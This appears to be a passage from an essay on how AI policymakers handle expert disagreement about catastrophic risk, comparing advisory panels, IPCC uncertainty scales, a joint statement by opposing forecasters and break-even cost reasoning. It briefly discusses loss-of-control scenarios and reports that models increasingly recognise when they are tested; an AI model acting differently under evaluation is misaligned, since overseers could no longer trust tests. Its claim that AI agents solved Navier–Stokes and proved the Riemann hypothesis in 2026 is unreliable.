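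A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger reply, that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it. They recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why those policies should not also have to be beneficial if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and a person could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

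Their criticism of false precision is stronger. An official who received only the figure of 1.7% would not know that another common rule gives 10%, or that the people consulted disagreed widely. The two original estimates contain more information than any pooled figure. They show, for example, that even people the institute recruited for their scepticism did not put the risk at one in a million.

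Another reader pointed out that a probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on a number. For example, the worried group's estimates in *Roots of Disagreement* fell partly because politicians were paying attention to the risk. If politicians relaxed because of the lower estimates, they would remove one of the reasons for them. Scientists can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, but AI has no natural "do nothing" case, because companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. An official could avoid some of this difficulty by asking each camp for two probabilities, one with a particular measure in place and one without it. The worried camp might say that compulsory testing would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, and the sceptics that it would make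 no difference to their 0.12%. The camps would then disagree about what testing achieves, which researchers have a better chance of studying.

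## Expert panels that advise governments on AI, and decisions when experts disagree

Governments usually consult a panel of experts, whose members have to agree on a text, rather than question each camp separately. Three international panels now advise governments on AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, another works for the United Nations, and a third helps the European Union enforce its AI Act. How much of the experts' disagreement officials see depends on who sits on the panel and how its members describe the points they cannot agree on.

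### How the panels choose their members

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Governments nominate advisers, and a chair leads independent writers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission appoints members |
| Size | 33 writers and 24 senior advisers in 2026, plus nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | 40 | 60 |
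| Links with AI companies | Companies review drafts | Members disclose their interests | Members cannot work for AI providers |
| Main output | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026 | Advice and alerts to the EU's AI Office |

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments nominate experts who comment on drafts but cannot overrule the writers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers, of whom 14 worked at universities and 12 at think tanks and specialist research groups, several of which focus on advanced AI. About two thirds of the senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers, and Daron Acemoglu is the only economist.

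The advisers' opinions vary more than their disciplines. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy, are both computer scientists. Forecasting studies have found far more disagreement within fields than between them, so a panel of computer scientists with opposing views could represent expert opinion on AI better than a panel from many fields whose members share one outlook. A wider mix of disciplines still helps a panel find and judge evidence. Without labour economists, for example, it could easily misread research on wages.

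More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the UN's open competition for seats on its AI panel, according to the panel's FAQ. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also mentions an objection that the panel's mandate went too far.

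The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the members' names and countries but not their disciplines. Judging by their public careers, roughly three quarters are computer scientists or engineers. The others include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online; and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

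The European Commission sought experts in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact for the EU panel, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The EU panel has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the UN panel. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. One UN panel member works at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Excluding company staff removes one incentive to play down or exaggerate a product's abilities, but it also excludes people who have seen unreleased models.

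Disclosure has not satisfied the UN panel's critics. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has yet to explain how it secures and demonstrates its independence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

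The three panels also share people. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel with Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. According to the University of Cambridge, five current and former members of one of its research centres joined the EU panel. One of the five helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and two others reviewed it informally. Officials should therefore not treat a conclusion shared by all three panels as three independent opinions.

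*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lead the effort to form that consensus. This would put researchers from a single field in charge of questions that economists, lawyers and others are also qualified to answer.

### How the panels word disagreement

Under its rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* should seek consensus but also explain where and why experts disagree. If its writers cannot agree, it can note dissenting views.

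For example, the 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because they could be so severe. They cite six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are implausible. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

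This wording is fair to both sides, but it doesn't give probabilities or say how many experts hold each view. It also contrasts two opinions that one person could hold. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, the median among sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement*, might call it implausible and still think it merits attention. An official cannot tell from this wording whether experts' estimates differ by a factor of two or two hundred.

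Bengio and colleagues are more helpful about jobs. They explain that economists' forecasts differ partly because of different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. An official can then see which assumption leads to which forecast, and watch for evidence about each assumption.

The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The preliminary report represents what the panel calls "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Its executive summary warns that AI's abilities are advancing faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The summary doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely those outcomes are. Someone who puts the chance at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept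 the word "may", so the warning isn't very informative.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less than four months between its first meeting and publication, so a later report may go further. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council add footnotes with dissenting opinions and be able to change the text by a two-thirds majority. The footnotes would have shown readers where members disagreed, but the power to amend could have let a majority remove findings it disliked. The UN adopted an arrangement in which it does not review or approve the panel's findings.

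The EU panel has a narrower job. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) lists its tasks as advising on systemic risks, model classification and testing methods, and issuing alerts about emerging risks. A report can describe two views of a model and leave the decision to others, but the panel's members will sometimes have to decide whether to issue an alert.

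The panels also cover different subjects. The first full Safety Report, in 2025, discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves most of these topics to other bodies, including the UN panel, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. An official who reads only the Safety Report will therefore read more from one side of the dispute over what "safety" means.

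### The IPCC's two scales

The UN panel hopes to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming. Guidance from 2010 gives IPCC authors two separate scales for expressing uncertainty. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on the quality and amount of evidence and on how far it agrees. Likelihood expresses a probability in words:

| Term | Probability |
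|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales separate probability from confidence, which people often confuse. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be very confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a question might also answer 50%, but with very low confidence.

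The likelihood scale is a poor fit for AI catastrophe. "Unlikely" covers both 0.12% and 20%, so the two camps in *Roots of Disagreement* could agree that catastrophe is "unlikely". The bottom category does not distinguish 0.9% from one in a million, a difference that could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

The evidence differs too. Climate scientists can check several models, all based on well-tested physics, against long temperature records. By the time a panel on AI publishes, developers may have replaced the systems that researchers tested. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so more tests of the same kind may add little confidence about how a model will behave in use, a problem that temperature measurements do not have. Developers also keep some results private, so outside experts cannot assess all the evidence.

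Human choices affect both climate change and AI, so AI panels can borrow from climate science. The IPCC estimates the warming that would follow from several possible levels of carbon dioxide emissions, so it does not need to predict how much people will emit. The 2026 Safety Report similarly includes four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to faster progress. AI panels could also use the IPCC's confidence scale to separate well-documented harms, such as fake sexual images, from loss of control, where the evidence comes mostly from theory and laboratory experiments.

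### One answer or several

In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, objected to the demand that experts give officials a single answer. He thought this pushed experts to treat every problem as a risk with known outcomes and probabilities. He used "uncertainty" for cases where experts know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and "ambiguity" for cases where they disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes. In other cases, experts don't know what could happen at all. The chance of AI catastrophe is at best a case of uncertainty, while the argument between AI ethics and AI safety is largely a case of ambiguity.

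Stirling wanted "plural and conditional" advice, which gives several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each. A panel that had to agree on one probability of AI catastrophe would hide how much that number depended on who its members were and how it combined their estimates. It might also leave out a minority view that later turned out to be right.

Officials who receive several answers may pick the one they like, and industries have encouraged them to do so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasised scientists' doubts to delay regulation. If a panel reported only that the risk of AI catastrophe was between 0.12% and 20%, a minister could quote either end without giving a reason.

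The conditions in Stirling's proposal make this harder. Suppose a panel wrote that its low estimate assumes people will be able to detect and shut down a dangerous system. A minister who relied on that estimate would also be relying on the assumption, and opponents could ask what the government had done to test it. A determined minister could still go ahead, as they could if the panel had given a consensus. Panels could also state a consensus where one exists and give alternatives only where it doesn't, as long as they say which is which.

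### A statement by two opposed groups

Committee members can settle their differences with vague language, but public opponents who write together have more reason to be exact about what they still dispute. Two groups, each known for a widely read work on AI, wrote together in 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts effects like those of electricity or the internet.

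*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint statement by the two groups that wrote those works. It grew partly out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who was at the workshop, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. The others revised it until it represented their views.

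The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on eleven points. Several depend on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Much of the agreement on these two points follows from the definition, so it is less of a concession than it seems. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

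Their agreement on policy is more substantial. Both groups want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on aligning AI with people's intentions. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and they think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. But they disagree about what would happen later. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential for strong AGI because it expects other forms of control to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other forms.

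*Roots of Disagreement* found the same pattern, with the two groups holding similar expectations for the next few years and very different ones for later. But a forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, at least, that forecast failed in 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Anthropic's models produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An official who had treated the shared forecast as the safest part of the statement would have been mistaken.

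Such talks also have limits as a way to reach a compromise. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter has discussed why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, objects to classifying some risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Both groups may support an audit and still want very different things from the government if the auditor finds a problem. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to direct such debates towards strategies that would keep people in control of their lives and prevent dangerous instability between rival countries.

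### Deciding without an agreed probability

An official does not always need to know which camp is right. Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the probability p of a loss L by a fraction f. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution prevents a fraction f of that, so it is worth its cost if:

p × f × L > C

Dividing both sides by f × L gives the break-even probability:

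p > C / (f × L)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the loss would be 10,000 units, and the precaution cuts the risk of that loss by 10%. It is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried camp's 20% are both higher, so both camps should accept the precaution. If it cuts the risk by only 1%, the threshold rises to 1%, and only the worried camp should accept it.

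| Reduction in risk | Break-even probability | Expected saving at 0.12% | Expected saving at 20% | Who should accept at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 6 | 1,000 | Both camps |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 200 | Both camps |
| 1% | 1% | 0.12 | 20 | The worried camp |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.0012 | 0.2 | Neither camp |

The sceptics should accept a precaution that costs 1 if it cuts the risk by more than about 8.3%, while a cut of 0.05% is enough for the worried camp. The official needs to work out which camp is right only if the cut falls between these two figures.

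When the camps do divide, the official can compare the possible mistakes. Adopting the precaution that cuts the risk by 1% costs 1 and saves 0.12 if the sceptics' probability is right, for a net loss of 0.88. Rejecting it means missing a net benefit of 19 if the worried camp's probability is right. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret therefore favours adopting it. The rule needs no weights for the two camps, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever has the most extreme estimate. A third camp that put the risk at 90% would raise the possible regret from rejecting the precaution to 89, even if its members had no good evidence.

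Governments can also look for policies that work under several forecasts. CFG's *AI preparedness* describes five futures for Europe, including dominance of AI by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. It proposes twenty policies that its authors expect to perform well in all five. This avoids relying on one forecast, but the list is limited by the quality of the scenarios, and a policy that does well in all of them may be too modest for the worst one.

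In the break-even calculation, some of the disagreement shifts from p to f, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. In the first example, both camps accepted a precaution that cuts the risk by 10%. If that precaution were compulsory testing and the sceptics thought testing made no difference, their f would be zero and they should reject it at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development could even increase the risk, which would make f negative. A small rise in cost could also change the sceptics' decision. If the precaution cost 1.3 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.13%, just above their estimate.

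The size of the loss, L, is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what number to give human extinction. If L were 100 million times as large as the unit of cost, a precaution that cost 1 and cut the risk by 1% would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a million. With a large enough L, almost any measure would seem worthwhile, including measures that conflict with each other, such as a ban on advanced AI and a rush to build it for defence. Precautions can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

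People who think that rights limit what a government may do for a larger benefit believe some harms should not have a price. A program that wrongly refuses disabled people's claims might save taxpayers more money than the claimants lose. An official who added up only gains and losses would keep the program, but a law against discrimination could forbid it whatever the total. Even where prices make sense, the formula leaves out who pays for the precaution and who would suffer the loss. It is much more useful for comparing precautions against a harm that everyone wants to avoid than for deciding whose harms count.

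### Whether to wait for more evidence

Both the Safety Report and the UN panel's report describe a dilemma for governments. If officials act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require before it acts.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 colleagues called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Developers decide which incidents to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*,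 which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information. They propose 15 measures, including the registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments and mandatory incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

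They also criticise the 2024 article for failing to disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article states that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but does not name them. The omission is a good reason to insist on disclosure, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

The two sides moved closer in July 2025, when Bommasani's group, by then 20 scholars, published a new version of its case in *Science*. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) summarises it as an appeal to put scientific understanding first. The scholars also want governments to speed up the production of evidence, and they warn that industries have used demands for evidence as an excuse for inaction. They recommend tests before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms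 after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Much of this overlaps with Casper and colleagues' list and with the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams.

The break-even formula helps explain why people with such different views support these measures. If registering models cost 0.01 instead of 1 and cut the risk by 1%, with L still at 10,000, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, well below the sceptics' estimate. Registration might also reveal which camp's assumptions are more accurate, a benefit the formula does not count. However, Casper and colleagues assert that process rules cost little without measuring the cost. Filling in a form is cheap, but a thorough outside assessment of every powerful model might be expensive.

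Experts still disagree about which models the rules should cover. The scholars in *Science* warn against relying entirely on a model's cost or the computing power used to train it, since neither reliably indicates danger. Casper and colleagues agree that these are poor measures, but think governments may have nothing better until they can test models well themselves.

The scholars also point out that fields have different standards for evidence. In health policy, evidence usually means randomised trials or observations of patients, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. There is almost no evidence about loss of control by the first standard, but some by the second. Two officials who both promise to follow the evidence could therefore disagree about whether the same Safety Report contains any evidence on loss of control.
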